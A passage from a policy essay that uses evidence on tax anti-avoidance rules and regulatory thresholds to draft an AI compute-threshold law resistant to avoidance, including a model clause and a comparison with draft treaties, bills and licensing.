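Promoters disclosed 607 schemes in 2005–06 and only 9 in 2014–15 (HMRC, *Section 7*, 2020). Narrower rules can't explain the fall, because in August 2006 the duty to disclose widened from employment schemes and certain financial products to the whole of income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax (HMRC, *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics*, 2006). Disclosures still fell to 346 that year.

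Some observers took the decline in disclosures as a sign of deterrence. Out-Law News' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) reported the law firm Pinsent Masons' view that HMRC was taking a tougher line. HMRC later gave a different explanation for the drop after 2014. A disclosed scheme's reference number is one of three conditions that let HMRC demand the disputed tax early, so promoters who disclosed a scheme exposed their clients to that demand. HMRC believes this is why disclosures fell, since the number of people using schemes stayed about the same.

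The next table shows the disclosures alongside the number of users reported in HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* (2022).

| Tax year | Schemes disclosed | Individuals using schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 9 | 26,000 |
| 2015–16 | 13 | 27,000 |
| 2016–17 | 13 | 28,000 |
| 2017–18 | 15 | 44,000 |
| 2018–19 | 16 | 40,000 |

The user counts also have problems. HMRC attributes the jump in 2017–18 mainly to better detection. The count then falls to 31,000 by 2020–21, but counts for recent years are always too low at first, because HMRC often discovers when closing a case that the person had used the scheme for longer than it knew. Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* reported HMRC's first count for 2018–19 as 30,000, and two years later HMRC had raised it to 40,000. HMRC last updated these reports in November 2022, and TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting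 the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) criticised it for the delay.

The market had also changed by 2020–21, when about 99% of it consisted of schemes that disguise pay as loans or similar payments. Promoters sold these mostly to contractors and agency workers. The number of employers using schemes had dropped from 5,000 to 1,000. HMRC put that year's loss from marketed schemes at £0.4 billion, or about £13,000 for each individual user. About 25 significant promoters had closed since 2014, but HMRC estimated that 20 to 30 remained, many of them offshore.

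All three explanations therefore seem partly true. Some promoters gave up, others stopped disclosing, and those who stayed sold cheaper schemes to people on ordinary incomes. The National Audit Office had already concluded in 2012 that disclosure had "changed the shape of the market" without stopping some promoters from selling contrived schemes to large numbers of people (quoted in Tax Research UK's *The NAO verdict is that HMRC is in denial about tax avoidance* (2012)). HMRC was winning 86% of its avoidance cases in court at the time, but it had 41,000 open cases involving individuals and smaller companies.

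An AI regulator could repeat HMRC's mistake if reporting a distilled model automatically brought its developer under the safety duties. Developers would then have a strong reason not to report, and the regulator might take the lack of reports as evidence of compliance.

### The British panel's opinions

Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found 19 published opinions from the GAAR Advisory Panel, at least 80% of them about contrived pay schemes. A minister told Parliament in April 2019 that every case referred by then had ended in HMRC's favour. The panel has since rejected a scheme to avoid inheritance tax through an employee trust (HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026)) and another scheme to disguise pay (HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026)).

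The nineteen published opinions can affect far more than nineteen cases, because HMRC can apply one opinion to everyone who used an equivalent scheme. By 2021 it had issued more than 3,700 notices this way. The count is also incomplete, because HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can keep the taxpayer anonymous.

HMRC's winning record is weak evidence about whether the GAAR deters avoidance, because HMRC chooses which schemes to refer and can pick the ones it is most likely to win. The panel remarked in 2021 that a high proportion of its cases involved owners extracting money tax-free from their own companies, and that nobody should be surprised when it reached the same conclusion again. Either the earlier opinions had not deterred these owners, or HMRC was still working through schemes that predated them. If the GAAR has deterred more sophisticated companies, the panel would not have seen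 the plans they dropped.

### Comparing companies before and after a GAAR

International comparisons give better evidence because countries adopted their rules in different years. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, used a stacked difference-in-differences design. For each country that adopted or strengthened a rule, they compared the change in avoidance among its companies with the change over the same years among companies elsewhere, then pooled the comparisons. They found that avoidance fell significantly after a country acted, among both domestic and multinational firms. The effect was strongest among companies that had previously avoided the most tax.

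In an earlier draft from 2020, which used a simpler design, Cowx and Kerr estimated that a GAAR raised companies' effective tax rates by at least two percentage points. The effective rate is reported tax expense divided by profit before tax, so a company with $100 million of profit would report at least $2 million more tax. Among companies whose earlier avoidance was below their country's median, they found no clear effect. A well-aimed rule should produce this result, since most companies have no abusive schemes to give up.

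The main weakness is the use of effective tax rates, which also fall when a company claims a credit that the legislature wants it to claim. The draft also had to leave out loss-making companies. Governments tend to adopt a GAAR while getting tougher on tax in other ways. The draft tried to account for this by controlling for rules on foreign subsidiaries, internal prices and debt, and the effect shrank slightly but remained.

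Both versions found a larger effect where the taxpayer has the burden of proof. Canada and Britain put the burden of proving abuse on the authority, so their rules may deter less avoidance than the average across all countries. However, countries that put the burden on taxpayers may differ in other ways, such as how often they audit.

*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) followed 517 companies in China from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after a GAAR took effect on 1 January 2008. But on the same day China cut its standard corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%, which made avoidance less profitable regardless of the new rule. The Chinese result is therefore much weaker evidence than the international one.

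### American companies after 2010

The American codification of economic substance is hard to study for the same reason. Congress applied section 7701(o) to the whole country at once in March 2010. Courts had already been using the doctrine for decades, so the biggest change was the penalty. Until 2022, the Internal Revenue Service required its examiners to get senior approval before using the doctrine, which made the threat of a penalty less credible. Cowx and Kerr left American companies out of the main sample in their draft because there were so many that they could have dominated the results.

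In the same year, large companies also had to start listing their uncertain tax positions on a new form, Schedule UTP, if they had set money aside for them in their accounts. In *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes* (2017), Erin Towery compared companies' accounts with their confidential tax returns. After the form appeared, companies set aside less money for uncertain positions but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently changed their accounting so that they could keep the positions without reporting them on the form. A researcher with only the published accounts could have concluded that companies had become more cautious.

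### Limits on interest, and what companies did instead

A multinational can reduce its tax by having a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from one in a low-tax country and deduct the interest. Since 2019, EU countries have generally had to cap a company's deduction for net borrowing costs at 30% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A company with €10 million of such earnings and €5 million of net borrowing costs can deduct only €3 million.

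*More Is Not Always Better* (Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, 2026) reviews the research on limits on interest deductions and finds robust evidence that they reduce tax-motivated lending within corporate groups. The EU's version also covers ordinary bank loans, and this has harmed businesses. One of the reviewed studies, De Simone et al. (2025), found that affected companies cut investment by 18% and risk-taking by 13%. The companies most constrained by the cap are often those with low profits that need outside finance, rather than the rich multinationals the EU was worried about. A drafter who widens an AI rule to leave no gaps could likewise place most of the burden on developers who had no plan to avoid it.

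Companies can also switch avoidance methods. *Substitution Across Methods of Profit Shifting* (Maria Saunders-Scott, 2015) found that where governments restricted interest deductions more tightly, multinationals' subsidiaries reported lower profits before interest. This suggests the groups were moving profits through the prices their subsidiaries charge each other, although Saunders-Scott inferred this from the profits and did not observe the prices. Looking only at the method a rule targets could therefore overstate how much the rule reduces avoidance.

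Total profit shifting by European multinationals seems to have fallen. Among companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index, profit shifting lowered effective tax rates by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points in 2011–2017 but by only 0.5 to 0.6 points after 2018, according to research that Koch and colleagues cite. The principal purpose test began to enter tax treaties in 2018, the interest cap and the EU's GAAR followed in 2019, and large companies had recently started to report their profits country by country. Because these changes came so close together, the figures can't show how much the principal purpose test contributed.

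Estimates of profit shifting are also sensitive to how income is counted. A well-known estimate put American tax losses from profit shifting in 2012 at between $77 billion and $111 billion. When two researchers removed double-counted income, the estimate fell to about $11 billion.

### How researchers measure bunching

Bunching is an excess of firms or products just on the side of a legal threshold where the rules are lighter. To measure it, researchers count the firms at each size and fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold. They use the curve to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the law. The excess is the actual number of firms just below the threshold minus the estimate.

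Suppose stricter duties begin at 50 employees. The curve predicts 105 firms with 47 employees, 100 with 48 and 95 with 49, or 300 in all. If there are 480, the excess is 180. Dividing that excess by the predicted average of 100 firms at each size gives a bunching estimate of 1.8. There should also be fewer firms than predicted just above the threshold, where the extra firms would otherwise have been.

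In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and take on many other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that far more reported 49 employees than 50. From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the total loss at 3.4% of national income, mostly because French wages could not fall to absorb the cost, but this figure depends heavily on their economic model.

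The employee counts may be unreliable. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, compared different official records and concluded that much of the cluster came from under-reporting. A firm that has 53 employees and reports 49 is evading the law, while one that stops hiring at 49 is avoiding it. Both report 49, so bunching in self-reported figures could come from either. The same would be true of compute totals that developers report themselves.

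American securities law has thresholds based on public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found significant bunching at several of these thresholds, which regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. It used this bunching to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. Bunching at several thresholds is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the cost estimate assumes that companies near a threshold resemble the rest.

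One of these lines exempted companies with a float below $75 million from an expensive audit of their internal controls. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) reports that small companies that stayed below it invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news than comparable firms. So some companies will give up real business to stay under a line, even when they could comply with the rule.

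Under the EU's country-by-country reporting rules, multinationals with group revenue above €750 million must tell tax authorities how much profit, tax and staff they have in each country. Researchers have used this threshold mainly to compare companies on either side of it. *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, 2020) found that effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points among companies that had to report, but found only limited evidence that they shifted less income. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2022) found that such companies increased their investment and staff in low-tax European countries. They may have been adding real activity to justify profits that they already booked there. These comparisons would be biased if many companies deliberately held their revenue below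 €750 million, because the two groups would then differ in more than size.

### What the AI laws have produced so far

New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, so no one can have been penalized under them. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. In California, no court has ruled on the accusations against OpenAI under SB 53, and any penalty in the attorney general's lawsuit would be imposed under other laws. A lack of fines this early would not show whether developers are complying.

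The number of models that developers notify to the Commission will be just as hard to interpret. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk. Researchers need an independent count to judge whether that list is complete. Epoch AI, for example, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025. If a model in the independent count is missing from the list, its provider may be avoiding the Act. But the model may also not be sold in Europe, the outside estimate may be wrong, or the model may have come out before August 2025, in which case its provider has until August 2027 to comply.

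It is even harder to show that a developer kept a training run below a compute threshold because of the threshold. Nvidia's chips show that a company will design a product to fit a published limit, but chip specifications are published and those of training runs usually are not. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, but its statement doesn't give the exact totals or the reasons.

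A bunching study would need many models and accurate totals of training compute. Suppose developers trained 40 models with between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On average, about 1.8 of them would fall between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26, and the probability of six or more falling there by chance would be about 1%. But if outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations could appear anywhere from about 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the cluster would disappear. Even the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows would make the cluster much harder to detect.

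Regulators could make such a study possible by collecting audited compute totals from developers both well below the line and above it. They would also need to know how much each developer relied on distillation, because a cluster of models just under the limit would be more suspicious if the models were unusually capable. The best test would be a change in the threshold. If a legislature lowered it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations and the cluster of models just below it moved too, engineering convenience would be a poor explanation. A single developer's training plans from before and after the law was announced would be more informative about that developer than any of these statistics.

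## What would an AI red line that resists avoidance say?

Legislators will have to draft AI red lines before anyone has good data on how developers avoid them. They can borrow most of the provisions they need from tax law, but they should adapt them to account for the ways AI differs from tax.

### Where the tax analogy breaks down

A tax authority that discovers a scheme years late can often still collect the unpaid tax with interest, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights (the trained parameters), because other people will have copied them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted their treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. They write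 that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations, many with published weights. Their treaty restricts large-scale further training of those models, because they don't think governments could stop people from using them.

This objection holds against tax law's remedies, but not against the tests courts use to recognise avoidance. A regulator can apply the same tests before a model is released, provided it hears of the plan in time and has the power to make the developer wait. The damage is also easier to limit when a model runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off.

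Tax authorities have specialised courts and ninety years of precedent, while no court has decided an avoidance case under an AI law. But only a few companies train the largest models, so a regulator could read every large training plan, which no tax authority could do with every return. It could also publish rulings and expert opinions instead of waiting for lawsuits. It would still learn slowly, because a few companies produce few disputes.

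The due-process objection is more serious. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so the bill may ban products that companies now sell. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors' summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for attempts to "violate or circumvent" the bans. If "circumvent" could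 include distillation, an engineer might risk prison for using an ordinary technique.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A drafter can address this problem by reserving prison for clear acts, such as lying to the regulator or defying an order. A developer that misjudges a broad anti-avoidance rule should have to run the safety tests and, at worst, pay a fine.

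A red line's purpose may also be harder to state than a tax's. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test for that, so a judge would struggle to decide whether a training run defeats the purpose of a ban on superintelligence. But judges have disagreed about the purposes of tax provisions too. A drafter can make the judge's task easier by naming abilities that testers can measure, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, although the list will miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

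### A model clause

This clause is written for a national law that uses the same compute limit as the American state laws. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. *Purpose.* This Act exists to ensure that nobody releases or relies on a dangerous model before its developer has tested it and adopted adequate safeguards. A model is dangerous if it could substantially help someone to kill many people or carry out a major cyberattack, or could cause serious harm outside its developer's control. The numbers in this Act help the regulator to find dangerous models. They do not permit anyone to leave one untested.

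2. *Red line.* A developer must not release a covered model, or use it for anything except testing, until the developer has completed the required safety tests, adopted the safeguards they show to be necessary and sent the results to the regulator. A model is covered if section 3, 4, 5 or 6 applies to it.

3. *Trigger.* The regulator must presume that a model is covered if its counted compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The developer may rebut this presumption with independent tests showing that the model is not dangerous.

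4. *Counting.* Counted compute includes every operation that anyone used to train the model, to train any model whose parameters it reuses, or to generate data for its training. Affiliates and people acting in concert count as one developer. If a covered model's outputs make up at least 1% of another model's training data, the presumption in section 3 applies to that other model above 10^25 operations. A person who adds fewer than 10^24 operations to someone else's model does not become its developer.

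5. *Designation.* The regulator may designate any other model as covered if it has good evidence that the model is dangerous. It does not have to show that anyone tried to avoid this Act.

6. *Avoidance.* The regulator may treat a model as covered if it proves that staying outside this Act was one of the main purposes of the way the developer arranged its work, and that leaving the model untested would defeat the purpose in section 1. It must consider how close the developer came to a number in this Act, whether the developer changed its plans because of that number, whether it divided or delayed work without an engineering reason, and how the model's abilities compare with those of covered models. Savings from avoiding this Act's duties are not a business reason. A developer has not avoided this Act if it would have done the same without it.

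7. *Notice.* A developer must notify the regulator 30 days before it begins training that it expects to exceed half of either number in sections 3 and 4. The notice must give the planned compute, any teacher models and any other companies involved. The developer must report major changes. Giving notice is not an admission. Anyone who supplies a model with more than 10^25 operations of counted compute must state the total.

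8. *Rulings and safe harbour.* A developer may ask whether this Act applies to a plan. The regulator must answer within 30 days and must keep to its answer if the description was complete and accurate. If a developer accurately discloses a plan and the regulator raises no objection within 30 days, the regulator may not fine the developer for that plan. The regulator may still designate the model.

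9. *Panel.* Before a final decision under section 5 or 6, the regulator must obtain an opinion from three independent experts, who have 14 days to give it. The regulator must publish the opinion without trade secrets, and a court must take it into account.

10. *Orders to stop.* If the regulator has reasonable grounds to believe that a developer has not tested a covered model, it may order the developer not to release or use the model for up to 30 days. The developer may appeal immediately. Only a court may extend the order.

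11. *Revision.* The regulator must review the numbers every six months and publish its reasons. A change takes effect after 60 days unless the legislature rejects it, and does not apply to training that has already begun.

12. *Penalties.* A developer that loses under section 6 must pay a fine equal to what it expected to save, unless it disclosed the arrangement before the regulator asked. Prison applies only to a person who knowingly lies to the regulator, hides a training run or defies an order.

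### Why the clause has these parts

The purpose section responds to Côté's argument in *Deans Knight* that legislators who draw a precise line mean to permit whatever falls outside it. The red line covers internal use as well as release, so a company could not keep an untested teacher model on its servers and use it to train other models.

Most developers can tell in advance that they are well below the compute trigger. As in Europe, the trigger creates only a presumption, so the developer of a large but harmless model can escape the duties. To do so, the developer must commission tests rather than rely on legal argument alone.

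The counting rules cover split runs, reused models and shell companies without requiring proof of motive. The limit for student models is a tenth of the usual one, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. The 1% minimum is meant to exempt developers whose training text happens to include some chatbot output, and the 10^24 minimum is meant to exempt people who adapt a published model. At Clark's prices, 10^24 operations cost up to about $1 million.

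Section 5 also takes designation from the EU's AI Act, but it replaces the Act's standard, which rises as models improve, with a fixed level of danger. A model that reaches that level does not become exempt when a more capable one appears.

The avoidance section leaves the burden of proof on the regulator, as general anti-avoidance rules do in Canada and Britain. Putting the burden on the developer would deter more avoidance, but a regulator with so little precedent will make mistakes. The fine makes up for some of the lost deterrence. If the fine in the earlier example rose from $10 million to the full $30 million saving, the regulator could deter the developer with a 25% chance of winning instead of 37.5%. A developer that discloses its scheme escapes the fine but makes the scheme much easier to defeat.

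Notice would give the regulator evidence that is otherwise hard to get. The company in the running example would have had to file its plan for 1.2 × 10^26 operations and then report the cut. Even a company that had planned from the start to stay under the limit would have to name its teacher model. Rulings and the safe harbour make uncertainty less of a burden for honest developers. They also make the regulator bear the consequences of its own silence, which Britain failed to do before the loan charge. The panel's short deadline matters because the order keeping the model off the market could expire before a slow opinion arrived.

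Anthropic's draft federal bill sets a much stricter standard for stopping a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. That standard might be reasonable for keeping a tested model off the market indefinitely, but it works badly when the dispute is about whether to test, because a developer that has avoided testing has no results that could prove the threat.

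The thresholds need frequent revision because the compute needed for a given ability appears to fall quickly. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that it drops to a third of its previous level each year. With a six-month review and a 60-day wait, it would fall by about half before a new threshold applied. But lowering the thresholds would gradually extend the rule to smaller companies, so the regulator should raise them again if it repeatedly finds that models at that level are harmless.

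### Three cases

For the distilled model, the clause counts the operations the teacher used to write its answers. This brings the company's total in the running example to 1.01 × 10^26 operations, so the presumption applies. If the teacher is a covered model, the presumption also applies at the lower number, because the trillion tokens it wrote make up about 3% of the company's training data.

The company might respond by buying only 300 billion tokens. The teacher's share would fall to 0.9% and the total to 9.75 × 10^25, below both thresholds. The regulator would then have to prove avoidance. The notice would show that the company had first planned a larger run, and the company would have to explain why it stopped just short of both thresholds. The company would also have lost most of the distillation that was supposed to make up for training on less text.

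Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the second company has added far more than 10^24, so it owes the duties even if it has never spoken to the first. If the two planned the work together, both owe them. The second company cannot claim it didn't know the total, because the first had to state how much compute it had used.

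*The honest efficiency gain.* A developer invents a better training method and, without using a teacher model, needs only 4 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 1.2 × 10^26. It does not have to give notice, and no presumption applies. It has not avoided the Act, because the method saves $56–80 million at Clark's prices and the developer would have used it even without the Act. If the regulator has good evidence that the model is dangerous, it can designate the model, and the developer must then test it, but the developer pays no fine and is not accused of wrongdoing. The developer may object that its ingenuity has earned it no relief from the duties, but training a dangerous model more efficiently does not make it safer.

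The case is harder if the same developer uses an honest method but stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. This is probably avoidance if the developer ended the run early to stay below the line when more training would have been worth its cost, but not if it was merely pleased to fall below the line. Only the developer's own records could settle which happened, so a ruling in advance would be safer for both sides.

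### Where the clause still fails

The clause does not count the operations used to run a finished model. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, let it reason for much longer before each answer, and have no obligations unless the regulator designated the model. The same is true of the biology laboratory that trains a dangerous model with 10^24 operations. The laboratory never has to give notice, so the regulator would depend on outside researchers or an employee to report the model. Lowering the notice threshold to 10^24 would help, but the regulator would then have to read many plans for harmless models.

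Published weights are a worse problem, because someone could download a tested model and remove its safeguards with far fewer than 10^24 operations. By then it would be too late to regulate the modification effectively, so the safety tests would have to check before release whether the safeguards survive further training. If the safeguards don't, the developer should not publish the weights.

The clause also does little about secret training runs, or about a developer that trains a model abroad and publishes it there for anyone to download. Stopping secret runs requires monitoring chips, and stopping foreign releases requires agreement between governments. Finally, developers can try to stay just below each minimum in the clause. The avoidance section applies to all of these minimums, but a regulator would soon run out of staff if it had to rely on that section every month.

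### What the draft treaties do below their caps

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22, developers could train without approval or monitoring. A separate cap of 10^23 would apply to further training, including that of models that predate the treaty.

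A very similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft treaty has the same caps but treats 30 days without a reply from the international agency as approval. The agency can extend that deadline repeatedly, though governments can appeal against excessive delay. The model clause is stricter in one respect, because under it a developer that gets no reply is protected from a fine but can still be required to test its model.

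The wide approval band achieves much of what an anti-avoidance rule would. Nvidia's H20 fell just below the American buffer zone for chips and was still worth selling. But a developer trying to escape the treaty's band would have to cut its operations from 10^24 to 10^22, a hundredfold reduction that would leave it with a much weaker model.

Chip limits protect the lower edge of the band. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The treaties also contain a targeted anti-avoidance rule, which forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape this requirement.

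The training caps have less protection of this kind. Neither text expressly adds successive runs together, so a developer could argue that ten runs of 9 × 10^21 operations on the same model each needed no approval. It could also train a small model on answers from an existing large one. Research bans are meant to limit what anyone can achieve this way. The book's treaty restricts research into better training methods, training spread over many sites and approaches to AI beyond machine learning, even when the research uses hardly any compute.

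Two details from the treaties would improve the model clause. The treaties count operations either as performed or as converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever total is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by choosing another number format. They also presume that anyone who exceeds the caps without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A national law could adopt a weaker presumption, that a developer that hid a training run did so to avoid the law.

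American bills also differ in who can revise their numerical limits. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a limit (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*) that officials could adjust (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill sets a higher limit, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). Congress Docket summarises the procedure for replacing that limit.

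| Draft | What the number triggers | Who can change it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Director-General for 30 days, then a council on which the US and China each have a veto | Scher and colleagues |
| Book's treaty | The same, but silence counts as approval | Director-General for 30 days, then a council, by majority if necessary | If Anyone Builds It |
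| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause from 10^25, then a federal charter | Secretary of a new AI department | Stan; Wilkins |
| Hawley bill | Federal testing above 10^26 | Secretary of Energy, with Congress's approval | LegisLetter; Congress Docket |

The 30-day emergency change is worth copying, because the clause's 60-day wait would be too long if someone published a method that cut the compute needed for training by 90%.

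### The case for a simple cap

Regulators can apply a hard cap without inquiring into purpose, convening an expert panel or predicting what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. They add that treaties often use numbers to prevent disputes about the meaning of words. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Governments that distrust each other can verify a number more easily than a judgement about whether someone has defeated a treaty's purpose.

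A cap far below current practice is also hard to avoid. The company in the running example would have to cut its compute 120-fold, from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 10^24. Even a tenfold saving from distillation would leave it at twelve times the cap. But if better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would close the remaining gap in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues therefore add research bans to the cap, but these bring back the difficult definitions that a simple number was supposed to avoid.

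The cap would block a lot of useful AI development. It is below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, so developers could not replace most of today's leading models without a special exemption. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty gives up beneficial AI, and would exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected more broadly that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and productivity (ITIF 2026). Which side is right depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, as Scher and colleagues do for the sake of argument, can reasonably accept those losses. A legislature that only wants companies to test dangerous models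 before release does not need such a low cap.

### The case for licensing

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it acts, so the regulator doesn't have to discover a scheme and then prove its purpose. The regulator can set conditions on distillation, internal use or work shared with other firms, and change them when it renews the licence. Stan reports that, after the pause, the Sanders–Casar bill would require a charter for any company that builds or sells advanced AI. According to Wilkins, licensed laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. Inspectors with that access could see changes of plan that a company had left out of its notice.

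Other proposals stop short of a full licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy covered systems, and ban the most dangerous ones.

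For developers above the trigger, a licensing requirement would probably be harder to avoid than the model clause. But a licensing law still has to define who needs a licence. If it covers anyone who uses 10^25 operations, a developer can stop just short of that number, so the law needs the same counting rules and power of designation as the clause. If it covers everyone who builds AI, the regulator will have to process applications from universities and start-ups whose models pose no danger.

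Licensing also gives officials more power over who may compete. Under MIRI's treaty, Chinese and American inspectors could each refuse a training run by a company from the other country without having to find that the model was dangerous. A domestic agency might favour established laboratories because they know how to complete its forms, or delay a rival's application until its research was out of date. Deadlines and appeals would limit this, though a company might hesitate to sue an agency whose permission it will need again.

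The choice between requiring notice and requiring permission depends partly on what regulators can do after release. If most dangerous models stay on company servers, notice and orders to stop may be enough, because a regulator that makes a mistake can still have the model withdrawn. If developers routinely publish the weights of such models, one missed notice could lead to an irreversible release, so requiring permission first is much easier to justify.
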